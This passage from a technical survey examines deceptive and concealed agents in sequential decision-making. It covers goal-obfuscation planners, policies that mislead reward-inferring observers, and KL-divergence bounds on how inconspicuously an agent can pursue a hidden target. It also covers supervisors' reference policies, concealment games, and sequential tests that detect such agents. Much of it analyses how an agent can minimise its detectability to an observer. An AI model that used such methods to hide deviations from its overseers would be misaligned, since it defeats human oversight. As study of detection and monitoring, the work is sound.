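The robot's gain also depends on knowing α. If the observer's α is actually 10, taking the wrong road lowers the observer's probability for the true goal from 0.55 to 0.45. The robot still uses two extra units of effort, but the effect is much smaller.

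### The maximum-entropy observer

The observer on the two roads is a small version of the one that Savas and colleagues use. Theirs is based on the principle of maximum entropy, which here means that the observer expects the agent to keep its costs down while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. Three things define this observer: a prior probability for each goal, a cost for each action in each state, and the parameter α. In a grid where moves always succeed and α is small, the probability it gives to a goal G is roughly proportional to

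prior of G × exp( (reduction in the cheapest remaining cost to G) / α ).

The formula depends only on the starting state and the current state. The effort the agent has already spent is the same for every goal, so it cancels, and a strange detour never counts as evidence in itself. A person who watched a van drive up to one warehouse, turn round and leave might wonder whether the driver was trying to mislead them, but this observer has no hypothesis in which the agent is deceptive.

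The agent's planner takes these probabilities as given and minimises the total cost over the path. For exaggeration, the cost of a state is high if the observer favours the true goal there and low if it favours a decoy. For ambiguity, the cost is the sum of the differences between the probabilities of the goals. One linear program finds the lowest total cost, and a second finds the policy that achieves it most quickly.

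Ambiguity in this sense depends on the modelled observer's belief at each state, so it can differ from real uncertainty. In the two-road example, the modelled observer is 88% sure of something whichever road the robot takes, so each step counts as equally unambiguous. Tossing a coin to choose the road therefore doesn't improve the robot's ambiguity score. The planner picks the direct road because it is shorter, although the coin toss is the one rule that would have kept an informed observer guessing.

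Something similar happens in the paper's grid experiment, where each step costs 10. When α is 20 or more, the modelled observer expects such aimless behaviour that no path can mislead it, and the agent takes a shortest path to its goal. By its formula, the observer learns almost nothing from this path, but anyone who knew how the agent plans could infer the goal from the direction of travel.

An informed observer could infer the goal by running the planner once for every candidate goal and comparing the outputs with the path it sees. In a grid without random moves, each run gives essentially one route, so the observer can identify the goal as soon as the routes separate. If the dynamics are random, each run gives a path distribution, from which the observer computes a likelihood for each goal. The observer needs the same inputs as the planner, including the agent's estimate of α and any deadline.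 In a case study on the streets of Manhattan, the agent drove straight to its goal if it had to arrive within 30 minutes with probability 0.8, but headed for the decoy first if it had 40 minutes. An observer who knew the deadline could tell whether the agent was initially heading for its goal or for the decoy.

Savas and colleagues do have evidence that ordinary people resemble the modelled observer. They recruited 320 people online and showed them part of a path through a 9 by 9 grid with two possible goals. Each of 16 groups of 20 saw a different combination of planning method and path length. The new planner's exaggerated paths produced ten times as many wrong guesses as shortest paths, and twice as many as an earlier method based on gradient descent. They misled people up to about the halfway point. In a second study, with 240 people and four goals, the new planner beat a heuristic that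 heads for the decoy nearest to the true goal. The rate of wrong first guesses did not differ significantly between the new planner and gradient descent, but the difference was significant when people had two guesses.

The results show that the method works on people who meet it once. Because the groups were separate, no participant could compare methods or get used to one. In the two-goal grid, participants who knew that the agent exaggerates could have reversed their guesses, which is better than chance wherever most people are wrong. Savas and colleagues leave for future work how sensitive their strategies are to knowledge of the observer's model.

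### Observers who infer rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what an agent wants by looking for a reward function that would make its observed behaviour sensible. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) design policies that mislead an observer who uses these methods.

The test case is a computer network of five machines, each of which can be normal, targeted, exploited or breached. One or two machines matter and the rest are decoys. The observer records 500 runs of 500 steps, estimates the rewards with one of three algorithms, and attacks the machine that seems most important. The agent is the defender, and it maximises its reward plus β times a term for deception. Depending on that term, the defender tries to make the observer pick any wrong machine ("diversionary"), pick a chosen decoy ("targeted"),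 or stay undecided between the real machine and a chosen decoy ("equivocal").

The paper's three theorems, one for each type of deception, show that the reward the defender gives up grows at most in proportion to β. They don't bound the observer's success. The evidence that deception works comes from simulations, and it looks strong. With one real machine and no deception, the neural-network observer found the real machine in 99 or 100 runs out of 100. With targeted deception at β = 0.02, it always picked the defender's chosen decoy, and the defender kept over 99.9% of its best possible reward.

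By the arithmetic above, an observer can always be right in 20% of runs by picking one of the five machines at random. One that is never right has therefore learned something and is using it badly. The simulations with one real machine give several examples:

- With diversionary deception at β = 0.4, the observer never picked the real machine. If it had known this, it could have struck its own answer off the list and chosen among the other four, with a 25% chance of success.
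- With equivocal deception at β = 250, it picked the real machine in 19 runs and the chosen decoy in 81, and never any of the other three. Attacking the runner-up instead would have worked in roughly 81 runs.
- With diversionary deception at β = 0.9, it found the real machine in 42 runs, twice as often as by chance. More weight on deception had made the defender easier to read.

A fully informed observer could also run the defender's optimisation for every pair of a real machine and a chosen decoy. There are only 20 pairs, and the observer could compare the resulting policies with 250,000 recorded steps. Its success would depend on how much the 20 policies differ, which the paper does not measure.

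The deception also relies on all three algorithms summarising the record by averages over the visited states and actions. The defender controls these averages through how often it visits each state and takes each action. Kim and colleagues report that some values of β mislead all three algorithms at once, so a defender using such a value need not know which of the three the observer uses. However, all three assume that the recorded behaviour is an honest attempt to earn reward. The researchers list observers that expect deception and react to it as future work.

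### When the observer reruns the planner

Researchers in automated planning have addressed the problem more directly. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) consider an observer who knows the agent's possible actions and candidate goals but receives only a coarse signal after each action. A plan is k-ambiguous if its full sequence of signals is consistent with at least k of the goals.

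The demonstration used a kitchen robot whose goal was to add sugar to a cup without revealing whether it was adding sugar or salt. The robot asked the human to stir, and while the human was distracted, it picked up an unlabelled container and poured. The human could tell only that the robot had picked up an ingredient and poured an ingredient, which fit both goals.

The paper states that its guarantee assumes the observer "does not have access to the process of plan computation". Signals are consistent with k goals if the agent could have produced them while pursuing any of those goals, even if the planner would produce them for only one. The planner searches in a fixed order and returns the first suitable plan it finds, so an observer with a copy can run it for each goal and see which runs reproduce the signals. If only one does, the observer learns the agent's goal despite k-ambiguity.

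The kitchen robot may well pass this check. It can use its distracting request and its disguised way of picking things up for salt as well as sugar, and the two plans would then give identical signals. A more typical case is the paper's example with four toy blocks, where the true goal is to put A on B. With the coarser of two sensors, the plan starts with the six actions of an ordinary shortest plan for that goal, then adds six more that mostly pick blocks up and put them down again. There is no reason to expect the planner to produce the same twelve signals for a different true goal.

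Kulkarni and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the planner's search if the observer has access to the planner. This prevents an exact match, but the observer can run the noisy planner many times for each goal. If the signals it saw appear in 30% of the runs for one goal and 5% of the runs for another, the evidence favours the first by 6 to 1. Noise protects the agent fully only if every goal in the group leads to the same distribution of signals.

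*Resource Bounded Goal Obfuscation in Adversarial Environments* (Kulkarni, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) is the usual reference for a stricter standard, under which obfuscation is secure only if the observer gains nothing by rerunning the algorithm with different goals. An agent can meet this standard by fixing the group of k goals with a rule that ignores which one is true, finding a single sequence of signals that at least one plan for each goal can produce, and always producing that sequence. The distance between the signal distributions for any two goals in the group is then zero. This guarantee is of the durable kind and satisfies Kerckhoffs's rule.

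It also relies on strong assumptions about the setting. If the observer sees every state, plans for different goals must look different by the time they end, so the agent can hide its goal only along a stretch that the routes share.

The entropy measures in the work on opacity already meet the same standard, because Shi and colleagues assume that the observer knows the agent's policy. Their algorithm may stop at a suboptimal policy, but the entropy calculated for that policy holds whether or not a better one exists.

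An observer who knows less does worse on average. An observer's score is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the truth, so a higher score is worse. The lowest possible score is H(Z|Y), and a mistaken model adds the KL divergence between the correct belief and the observer's own, averaged over what the observer sees. For the robot that tosses a coin between the two roads, the informed observer scores 1 bit. The modelled observer, who is 88% sure each time and wrong half of the time, scores 1.63 bits. For the robot that always takes the wrong road, the informed observer scores 0 and the modelled observer scores 3.07 bits. A designer who looked only at the modelled observer would choose the second robot.

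### What ignorance costs the observer

The likelihood-ratio test of Karabag and colleagues requires the observer to know the agent's policy. Most real observers know only the reference, but this often gives the agent very little extra concealment.

An observer could start by guessing the missing policy. If the agent's true distribution is A and the guess is B, the running total grows on average by

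KL(A||reference) − KL(A||B)

per episode, so a bad guess costs the divergence between the truth and the guess. The mixing agent ends in s3 with probability 0.2. An observer who guesses 0.15 gains 0.035 nats per episode and needs about 130 episodes at a 1% false-alarm level, by Wald's approximation, instead of 104. If the guess is 0.3, the gain is 0.019 nats and the wait about 247 episodes. At 0.4 the total falls on average, and the observer may never flag the agent at all.

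Considering many candidate policies at once is safer. The observer can list m of them, compute the likelihood ratio for each, and average the ratios. When the agent is innocent, each ratio has an expected value of 1, so the average does too, and a sequential observer can keep its old threshold with the same limit on false alarms. When the agent is concealed and its policy is on the list, the average is at least 1/m times the ratio for that policy. The logarithm of the average is therefore at most ln m below the log-likelihood ratio of a fully informed observer.

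How long does the list have to be? Suppose one probability is unknown. If the nearest candidate is off by a small amount δ, the mismatch after n episodes costs about nδ²/(2p(1 − p)) nats, where p is the true value. This stays constant if δ shrinks like 1/√n, so a list of the order of √n evenly spaced candidates is enough. With k unknown probabilities, the observer needs a list for every combination, or about n^(k/2) candidates. The penalty for ignorance is then

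ln n^(k/2) = (k/2) ln n nats,

plus a constant. The evidence against a concealed agent grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. A test of this kind is called universal because it eventually catches every agent whose deviation is of the kind it tracks, if that deviation stays the same from episode to episode.

A list whose length depends on n is awkward for an observer who has no fixed end date. For a single probability, information theorists replace it with a smooth weighting over all values from 0 to 1, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, which costs at most ½ ln n + ln 2 nats. An observer who tracks visits to s3 in this way needs enough episodes for

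0.0444n = ln 100 + ln 2 + ½ ln n,

which gives n ≈ 178. So complete ignorance of the mixing agent's policy delays detection from about 104 episodes to about 178. Both figures leave out the overshoot at the last visit. With the largest possible overshoot they become 119 and 195.

Even this delay arises only because the observer wants to be able to stop at any time and doesn't know what behaviour to expect. If the observer fixes the number of episodes in advance and suspects that the agent wants to reach s3 more often than it should, they can do as well as an observer who knows the agent's policy. The likelihood ratio increases with the number of visits for every visit probability above 0.1, so counting visits is the best test against all such agents. The rule "flag at 16 visits in 100 episodes" has the same error rates whether or not the observer knows the policy.

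The choice of what to track matters more. An observer who treats all three end states of the example as having unknown probabilities has k = 2. Leaving the constants aside, this raises the wait from about 161 episodes to about 226, and the extra flexibility brings no extra evidence against this agent, which changes only how often it reaches s3. In the 20 by 20 grid, an observer who tried to learn every transition probability would face up to 1,200 unknowns, three for each cell. After 1,000 episodes the formula puts the penalty at about 4,100 nats, compared with 2,662 nats of evidence. (This overstates the penalty, since the agent rarely visits most cells.)

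An observer of the same grid who tracks only the red state does far better. Innocent agents reach it once in 10,000 episodes, while the concealed agent reaches it in 30% of its episodes. The universal test at the 1% level flags the agent on its first visit if that visit comes within nine episodes, which happens with probability 96%.

An observer that knows neither the agent's method nor which cell is its target can run the test for all 400 cells and average the results. Averaging reduces the evidence by a further ln 400 = 6.0 nats. One visit to the red state is then no longer enough, but two are if the second comes within about the first 16 episodes. On average, the second visit comes after about seven episodes.

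Not knowing how the agent plans is therefore a serious handicap mainly when the deviation is spread thinly over many states, so that no single state's visit count reveals it. If the agent has to reach a particular place unusually often, the number of visits there can reveal the deviation.

### Flagging records that look improbable

A simpler observer might flag any record that is very improbable under the reference, without considering alternatives. This test reverses the ranking of the three policies that Karabag and colleagues compared on a random process and a San Francisco street map. The KL policy had the lowest likelihood ratios, but the L1 and L2 policies produced records that were more probable under the reference.

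In the likelihood-ratio comparison, each ratio has the policy being tested as its numerator, so each policy is tested against a different observer, one who knows exactly that policy. The KL policy minimises the expected ratio, so it must do best on average.

A short identity explains the other ranking. If the agent's path distribution is A, the average log-probability of its paths under the reference is

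−H(A) − KL(A||reference),

where H(A) is the entropy of the agent's own paths, in nats. The L1 and L2 policies have the larger divergence, which should make their paths less probable under the reference. Since their paths were more probable, their entropy must have been lower by more than enough to compensate. In other words, these policies repeated themselves more. They kept to routes that innocent drivers commonly take and left out much of the variety that innocent drivers also show.

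An observer who flags only improbable records misses this kind of deviation. Suppose an agent in the four-state process always ended in the state that β reaches with probability 0.8. After a hundred episodes, its record would be the most probable single record that the reference can produce, so this observer would never flag it, even though an innocent agent would produce that record with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion.

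The same test is also weak against the mixing agent. Under the reference, s3 and one of the other two end states each have a probability of 0.1, so flagging improbable records amounts to counting visits to both states together. With a threshold of 28 visits in 100 episodes, the false-alarm rate is 3.4% and the observer misses the mixing agent nearly 40% of the time. Counting only visits to s3 gives about the same false-alarm rate and a third as many misses.

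A universal test, which needs no knowledge of how the agents plan, does better against both. For the agent that always ends in the same common state, an observer who tracks visits to that state raises the alarm in the 31st episode, compared with the 21st for an observer who knew the policy in advance.

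## Observers who choose their own policy

Most of the observers discussed so far only choose how to test a record. Many real observers also influence what the record contains. For example, a supervisor writes the orders, a guard picks a place to stand, and a server accepts or refuses requests. The agent's divergence then depends on both its own policy and the observer's.

Suppose a building has two doors and a guard at one of them. Innocent visitors pick a door at random, without seeing where the guard is. Half of those at the unguarded door go in, but only one in ten at the guarded door does. The agent must always go in. This adds ln 2 = 0.69 nats to its divergence at the unguarded door and ln 10 = 2.30 nats at the guarded one, and choosing one door more often than the other adds a little more.

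If the agent knows that the guard always stands on the left, its best response is to take the right-hand door five times in six, which gives a divergence of 1.20 nats per visit. If the guard moves to the right, the same policy gives 2.28 nats. An agent that uses both doors equally has a divergence of 1.50 nats wherever the guard stands, and every other policy has a higher maximum. A bound that holds for every policy the observer might adopt is a minimax guarantee. If D(π, σ) is the divergence when the agent plays π and the observer plays σ, a best response minimises D(π, σ₀) for one particular σ₀, while a minimax policy minimises the largest value of D(π, σ) over all σ.

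The guard can get a matching guarantee by choosing the door by coin toss each day. Every agent that always goes in then has a divergence of at least 1.50 nats, even if it knows about the coin. Neither side can do better by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form an equilibrium with a value of 1.50 nats.

The agent may give up less for this protection than the divergences suggest. With the guard on the left, the observer's error rates after one visit sum to at least 0.30 against either of the agent's policies. If the guard moves, this lower bound stays at 0.30 for the policy that uses both doors equally but drops to 0.22 for the other policy.

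### Designing the reference policy

A supervisor who writes the orders chooses the behaviour the agent has to imitate. In the four-state example, the supervisor can order a mixture of α, which never leads to s3, and β, which leads there one time in ten, but the agent still needs to reach s3 in a fifth of its episodes.

| Share of β in the orders | Innocent agent reaches s3 | Smallest possible KL(agent‖reference) |
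|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.044 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.140 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.429 |
| 0% | 0 | infinite |

The last row is the order "always α", under which a single visit to s3 proves that the agent disobeyed. The agent first visits s3 after five episodes on average. But one of the states s1 and s2 can be reached only through β, so a supervisor who needs that state visited must sometimes order β, and a visit to s3 then no longer proves disobedience.

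Karabag and colleagues state the supervisor's problem as a maximin. Among the reference policies that do the supervisor's own tasks often enough, find the one for which

min over agents of KL(agent||reference)

is largest, where the minimum runs over all agents that reach their target with probability at least ν. The supervisor moves first and the agent replies, so the result is a guarantee for the supervisor. The agent's own figure of 0.0444 nats is a best response to one set of orders and lapses when the orders change.

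The problem assumes that the supervisor knows the agent's task. "Always α" works perfectly against an agent trying to reach s3. But if the agent were secretly trying to reach the state that α leads to, the same order would take it there every time, with zero divergence. Karabag and colleagues leave for future work the case where the supervisor has to learn the agent's task.

### Why the best reference is hard to find

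The agent's problem is convex, but the supervisor's is not, because the supervisor wants to maximise the KL divergence, which is a convex function of the reference. A convex function can have local maxima at several corners of the set of policies.

The paper shows this with a process in which the agent must always play an action that leads to q1 with probability 0.4 and to q2 with probability 0.6. The supervisor can order action α, which leads to q1, q2 and q3 with probabilities 0.32, 0.08 and 0.60, or action β, which leads to them with probabilities 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. "Always α" gives a divergence of 1.30 nats, "always β" gives 1.22, and an even mixture gives 1.20. A method that improves the orders step by step from "always β" would therefore stop there and miss "always α", which is better.

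Karabag and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the process unless P = NP. They construct processes in which the smallest divergence equals a constant minus half the logarithm of a product of two quantities, each linear in the supervisor's choices. Maximising this smallest divergence then means minimising the product. Matsui had already shown that this is NP-hard, because such a product can encode the set partition problem. This is the problem of deciding whether, given a list of requirements and a set of options that each meet some of them, there is a selection of options that meets every requirement exactly once.

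This hardness offers an agent little protection. It applies to finding the best reference policy in the worst case, but a supervisor benefits from any reference policy that is better than the current one. Finding a reference policy that merely achieves the supervisor's own tasks takes polynomial time.

The paper offers two practical methods. One uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into a small maximin problem at each state and repeatedly reconciles the solutions. It searches only for a local optimum, and Karabag and colleagues know of no convergence result that covers this use. The other method is a linear program that minimises the reference's probability of reaching the agent's target. If that probability can be reduced to zero, the resulting reference is optimal. Otherwise, it can be arbitrarily far from optimal. In the process above, the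 linear program returns "always β", which reaches q1 or q2 with probability 0.30 instead of 0.40. If α led to q2 with probability only 0.001, with the difference going to q3, "always α" would give 3.93 nats, but the linear program would still return "always β", which gives 1.22 nats.

One test of both methods used a 4 by 4 grid where moves go in the intended direction with probability 0.7. The agent has to reach a red cell with probability 0.3. The supervisor wants the agent to end in the green cell, which happens under any policy, so the supervisor's task doesn't restrict the orders. ADMM approached a limit of 0.150 nats after a few tens of iterations, and the linear program gave the same figure.

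A minimum of 0.150 nats is not much for a supervisor with complete freedom. By the data processing inequality, it implies that an innocent agent still reaches a red cell at least 10% of the time, even under the orders that make this rarest. The random moves therefore provide some cover whatever the supervisor orders. By Wald's approximation, catching the agent at a 1% false-alarm level takes about 31 episodes.

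The ADMM run also showed the danger of adjusting the reference against one particular agent policy. The algorithm adjusts the reference against its current version of the agent's policy. When the divergence from that version suddenly rose, the divergence from the best possible agent fell, because the reference was exploiting mistakes that a better agent wouldn't make.

### Limiting the damage

Some deviations are undetectable under any test, so a supervisor may care more about how much harm they do. Santi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs*, study a controller that sends actions to an actuator, which may secretly carry out different ones. The controller sees the states but learns its average reward only at the end. The researchers prove that, if the process keeps returning to all its states, a controller with an endless record will detect the deviation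 with certainty unless the actuator's policy gives the same transition probabilities between states as the ordered one. In that case, nobody can ever detect it.

In one of their examples, three actions earn rewards of 5, 3 and 4. The actions that earn 5 and 4 have identical effects on the next state, so the actuator can substitute the second for the first forever, which lowers the reward by 1 each time. If the action earning 4 earned only 1, a cautious controller would do better, leaving later states aside, to order the action that earns 3, since no mixture of the other two can imitate it. Santi and colleagues make the general point in their discussion, advising the controller to consider a policy's neighbours as well as its reward, but they do not work out how to choose the best policy on that basis.

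Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, model a similar contest as a continuous-time game. An attacker adds a bias to the natural disturbances of a machine, and the controller both steers the machine and watches for anomalies. The attacker maximises the controller's expected cost minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ is the weight the attacker puts on stealth. The KL divergence equals half the expected squared bias, integrated over time. Patil and colleagues first compute the attack against a controller whose policy is fixed and known, and then a pair of policies in which neither side gains by changing its own. The second calculation assumes that both sides know λ. They tested the approach on simulated vehicle navigation and cruise control.

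A controller can win this game without making attacks easier to detect. In a one-step version where each unit of bias does g units of damage to the controller, the best attack has a bias of g/λ, does damage of g²/λ and has a divergence of g²/(2λ²). If the controller halves g, both the damage and the divergence fall to a quarter of their previous values, so the attack is less harmful but also harder to detect.

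### Identity concealment games

In *Identity Concealment Games* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021), the observer can steer the agent into revealing situations but cannot redefine innocent behaviour. The observer plays against either a hostile agent or an innocent "average player". Both players act simultaneously at every step, and the next state depends on both actions. The agent wins if the game reaches any of a set of winning states. It must win with probability 1 and wants the win to look like an accident, since average players sometimes win too.

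The measure is the KL divergence between the distributions over complete runs of the game with the agent and with the average player, against the same observer. The observer's action probabilities and the dynamics cancel out of the likelihood ratio, so each step adds the divergence between the agent's action probabilities and the average player's. The observer affects the total only by changing which states occur.

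Let v(s) be the divergence still to come when the game is in state s. It is zero in a winning state, and elsewhere in the states that equilibrium play can visit it satisfies

v(s) = min over p of [ KL(p || average player at s) + max over q of the expected v(next state) ],

where p and q are the two players' action probabilities at s. The agent balances the cost of deviating now against the cost of being somewhere worse later, on the assumption that the observer will choose the worst. If the observer's policy is known, the best reply has a simple form: each action gets the average player's probability times exp(−expected remaining cost), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. At the two doors, with the guard on the left, this gives weights of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, hence one visit in six on the left.

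Neither player gains from remembering how the game reached its present state, because each step's contribution to the divergence depends only on the state and the action probabilities, and the average player's policy is stationary. The proof also has to exclude games that go on forever. Karabag and colleagues show that if the expected number of visits to a non-winning state is infinite, so is the divergence, because long stays become exponentially rare for an average player. They assume that the agent has some winning policy with finite divergence against every observer. A known theorem on stochastic games then gives an equilibrium in stationary policies.

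One of the paper's examples is a client that may be trying to overwhelm a server. An attacker wins if the server processes two of its requests at once. The server may reject each request only once. While a request is in progress, a real client that has not been rejected makes another with probability 0.1 at the first step, 0.3 at the second and 0.5 at the third. The paper reports that the server identifies attackers much more accurately with its equilibrium policy than by accepting and rejecting at random.

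Solving the equations with the probabilities listed in the paper gives an equilibrium in which the server rejects every request that it may reject, and the attacker's divergence is 1.93 nats per run. If the server decides by coin toss instead, the attacker's best reply has a divergence of 0.96 nats. An attacker that makes a request at every step has a divergence of 4.05 nats against the equilibrium server. The equilibrium attacker makes requests less often, and just after one starts, it makes another 31% of the time.

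At equilibrium, the agent's divergence (the average evidence per run) is at most the equilibrium value, whatever the observer does. A single run can give more evidence than this. At the two doors the value is 1.50 nats, but one entry past the guard gives 2.30 nats. The observer is also guaranteed that no agent that always wins can have a smaller divergence than the equilibrium value. Neither guarantee means that the agent is safe from detection. In the server example, a real client overwhelms the equilibrium server by accident in about 14% of runs, so a server that flags every client that does this never misses an attacker and has a false-alarm rate of about 14%. If it flags only clients that do this in both of two runs, the rate falls to 2%.

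The second example is a pursuit through city blocks, where the average player crosses an occupied intersection illegally 20% of the time and otherwise waits. When the agent is one block from a pursuer who is free to move, it always crosses, which reveals 1.64 nats of information in a single step. If the pursuer is also stuck, the agent waits almost as often as an average player would, and the step reveals 0.02 nats. By staying close, the pursuer creates more of the steps that reveal the most information.

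The guarantee no longer depends on a fixed observer, but other premises remain.

- Both players know the average player's policy, and that policy is stationary.
- Both see the current state and all of each other's past actions. An observer who sees less has less evidence, but an agent that cannot see the state may be unable to play its policy at all.
- The agent must win with probability 1. In the four-state example this would mean playing γ every time, at 2.30 nats per episode instead of 0.0444. Karabag and colleagues suggest a weighted penalty for losing where certain victory is impossible.

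The premise about the average player may be the weakest of these, because innocent people also react to the observer. If a server starts rejecting every first request, real clients may learn to retry immediately. That would give attackers cover that the equilibrium calculation doesn't include.

### Learning from recorded innocent play

An agent facing a poor observer can do better than the equilibrium value, as the attacker does against the coin-tossing server, but only if it knows the observer's policy. Ordinary learning algorithms discover the policy by exploring. They limit how many bad actions the agent takes before it plays well, but not how suspicious those actions look. Suppose an attacker tests the server's reaction by sending a second request just after the first starts, which real clients do one time in ten. Two such tests give 2 × 2.30 = 4.61 nats of evidence to an observer looking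 for exactly this behaviour, which is enough to raise the alarm at a 1% false-alarm level.

Karabag and colleagues therefore let the agent learn from records of average players, assuming that the observer's policy is stationary. The algorithm counts a state as known once the records contain at least m of the observer's actions there, and estimates the observer's policy from those actions. It then computes the agent's best policy as if reaching any unknown state were a win. When the agent reaches an unknown state, it behaves like an average player for the rest of the run, which keeps it inconspicuous but may make it lose the game.

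How many runs must the agent record? Let v* be the equilibrium value, ε the divergence it may have beyond the best possible, λ its tolerated chance of losing and δ the chance that the whole procedure fails. With S states and

w = (v* + ln 2 + ε)/λ,

the paper proves that

n ≥ ½ e^(2w) ln(4/δ) + 2S e^w m

runs are enough, provided that m is large enough as well. For a value of 1 nat and ε, λ and δ all equal to 0.1, w is 17.9 and e^(2w) is 3.8 × 10¹⁵. The whole first term is about 7 × 10¹⁵ runs, which would take 220 years to record at a million runs per second.

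The exponential comes from states that average players rarely visit. An agent with a divergence of about 1 nat can visit some state in a tenth of its runs even though average players almost never reach it. The proof allows for states that average players reach only once in e^w, or 60 million, runs. An agent can hardly know how the observer behaves in a state that is missing from its records. Tolerating more losses greatly reduces the first term, to about 2,400 runs with λ at 0.5.

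The bound gives a sufficient number of runs, but the paper does not show that so many are necessary. The first term could be smaller, because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events. The multiplicative Chernoff bound would replace e^(2w) with a modest multiple of e^w. The second term would remain, and it can be even larger than the first. With ten states, three actions and moderate values for the paper's other constants (C_max = 1, L = 5 and β = 0.5), m is about 38 million and the second term is 4.6 × 10¹⁶.

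In practice, far fewer runs may be enough. In the pursuit example, Karabag and colleagues gave the pursuer a poor policy and let the evader learn from recorded runs, with no guarantee for the numbers used. The evader's divergence fell below the equilibrium value. When the evader had too few runs relative to m, it kept reaching unknown states, acted like an average player there and often lost, sometimes more often than an average player does. With 100,000 runs and m set at 300,000, it knew no states and copied the average player.

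A successful learner also loses the minimax guarantee. Its policy is a best response to the policy the observer followed in the records, so an observer who later changes policy can expose the learner, as the guard does by moving to the other door.

### Choosing the next measurement

An observer who cannot influence the agent may still choose what to look at. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) credits the statistician Herman Chernoff with starting the study of this problem in 1959. Wald's sequential tests fix the source of the data in advance, whereas Chernoff let the observer pick a new experiment at every step based on the results so far. He proved that a particular randomised rule is asymptotically optimal as the error probability goes to zero.

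*Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) describes the rule for several hypotheses. At each step, the observer finds the hypothesis that best fits the record and draws the next measurement from a distribution that depends on that hypothesis. The observer stops when the likelihood of the leading hypothesis exceeds that of its closest rival by a set factor. The distribution solves a maximin problem, maximizing the rate at which evidence builds up against the rival that is hardest to exclude. According to *Information-Directed Random Walk for Rare Event Detection in Hierarchical Processes* (2016), this distribution can be difficult to compute when there are many hypotheses or experiments.

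Suppose that the observer in the four-state example has one camera, which can watch either s3 or the other end state that innocent agents reach a tenth of the time. A concealed agent might aim to reach one of these states in a fifth of its episodes. While the agent looks innocent, Chernoff's rule divides the camera's time equally between the two states. If the record starts to suggest that the agent wants s3, the rule keeps the camera there, which yields 0.044 nats of evidence per episode. Continuing to divide the time would yield 0.023, because the camera records almost nothing unusual at the other state. For an observer who demands very low error rates, adapting roughly halves the number of episodes needed to detect the agent.

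Chernoff's proof requires every measurement to distinguish every pair of hypotheses at least a little. Otherwise an observer with a wrong early guess might keep choosing measurements that cannot correct it. The 2012 paper removes this condition by having the observer occasionally choose a measurement at random, whatever the current guess. *Sequential Controlled Sensing for Composite Multihypothesis Testing* (2019) notes that Albert extended Chernoff's results to infinitely many possible parameter values, with some restrictions. The extension matters here because observers rarely have a short list of policies the agent might be using.

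Choosing measurements adaptively does not always help. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reports in its review that, for two known hypotheses and a fixed number of samples, measurements chosen in advance already achieve the best possible error exponent. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) separates the benefit of stopping at the right time from the benefit of adaptivity, and gives a condition under which the benefit of adaptivity grows logarithmically.

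Measurements also use resources. Chernoff's rule doesn't account for this, and *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023) points out that an observer who follows it and may use any set of sensors will therefore always use all of them. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes a rule that requires fewer measurements, for a controller whose sensors may be compromised. The controller probes a sensor only while the probability that the sensor is compromised lies in a middle range, where a probe is most informative.

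An agent can protect itself against this kind of observer with a minimax calculation. If its divergence is at most d per episode under every measurement the observer could choose, the chain rule limits the total over n episodes to nd, however the observer adapts. Suppose the observer can either watch s3 or use the imperfect action sensor described earlier in each episode. The mixing agent's divergence is 0.044 nats if the observer watches s3 and 0.051 if it uses the sensor. Over ten episodes the total is at most 0.51 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality the observer's error rates sum to at least 0.49. If the observer can use both devices in the same episode, the divergence is 0.191 nats per episode and the 0.51-nat bound no longer applies.

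In Chernoff's theory, only the observer can adapt, because the agent's behaviour is fixed under each hypothesis. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) reviews problems in which an adversary can also adapt, by choosing the distribution of each new sample after seeing the earlier ones.

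## Stationary behaviour and changes at an unknown time

Concealment guarantees can depend on stationarity in three ways. The observer may expect innocent behaviour never to change. The guarantee may cover only agents whose policies do not depend on time or history. It may also assume that the agent starts deviating at the first step. A guarantee can rely on one of these assumptions without the others, and the consequences differ depending on which one is false.

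### What a stationary reference makes possible

Karabag and colleagues prove that a stationary agent can be the least detectable one, but their proof requires a stationary reference. It starts by finding the states where the agent has reason to deviate. The agent has no reason to deviate once it has reached its target, or when it is in a group of states that innocent agents never leave and that doesn't contain the target, because leaving would reveal it and it can't reach the target by staying. It can therefore only have reason to deviate in states that innocent agents pass through and eventually leave.

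A finite divergence limits the average number of times the agent can visit those states. For example, suppose an innocent agent starts in such a state and returns to it with probability ½ after each visit, so it makes two visits on average. Based on the number of visits alone, an agent that averages ten visits has a divergence of at least 3.7 nats, and one that averages a hundred has a divergence of at least 64 nats.

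The last step uses convexity. If the reference is stationary, the divergence added by a visit depends on the next-state probabilities the agent uses on that visit, not on when the visit happens. An agent whose behaviour varies between visits can use its average behaviour on every visit instead. This changes neither the expected numbers of visits nor the chance of success, and it cannot increase the divergence. In the four-state example, an agent that plays γ in every ninth episode adds 2.30 nats each time, or 0.256 nats per episode, for an observer who knows the schedule. The mixing agent plays γ equally often but at random, and its divergence is 0.0444.

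This is also why the problem is computationally easy to solve. Karabag and colleagues optimise over the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The success requirement is linear in these numbers, and the divergence is convex in them.

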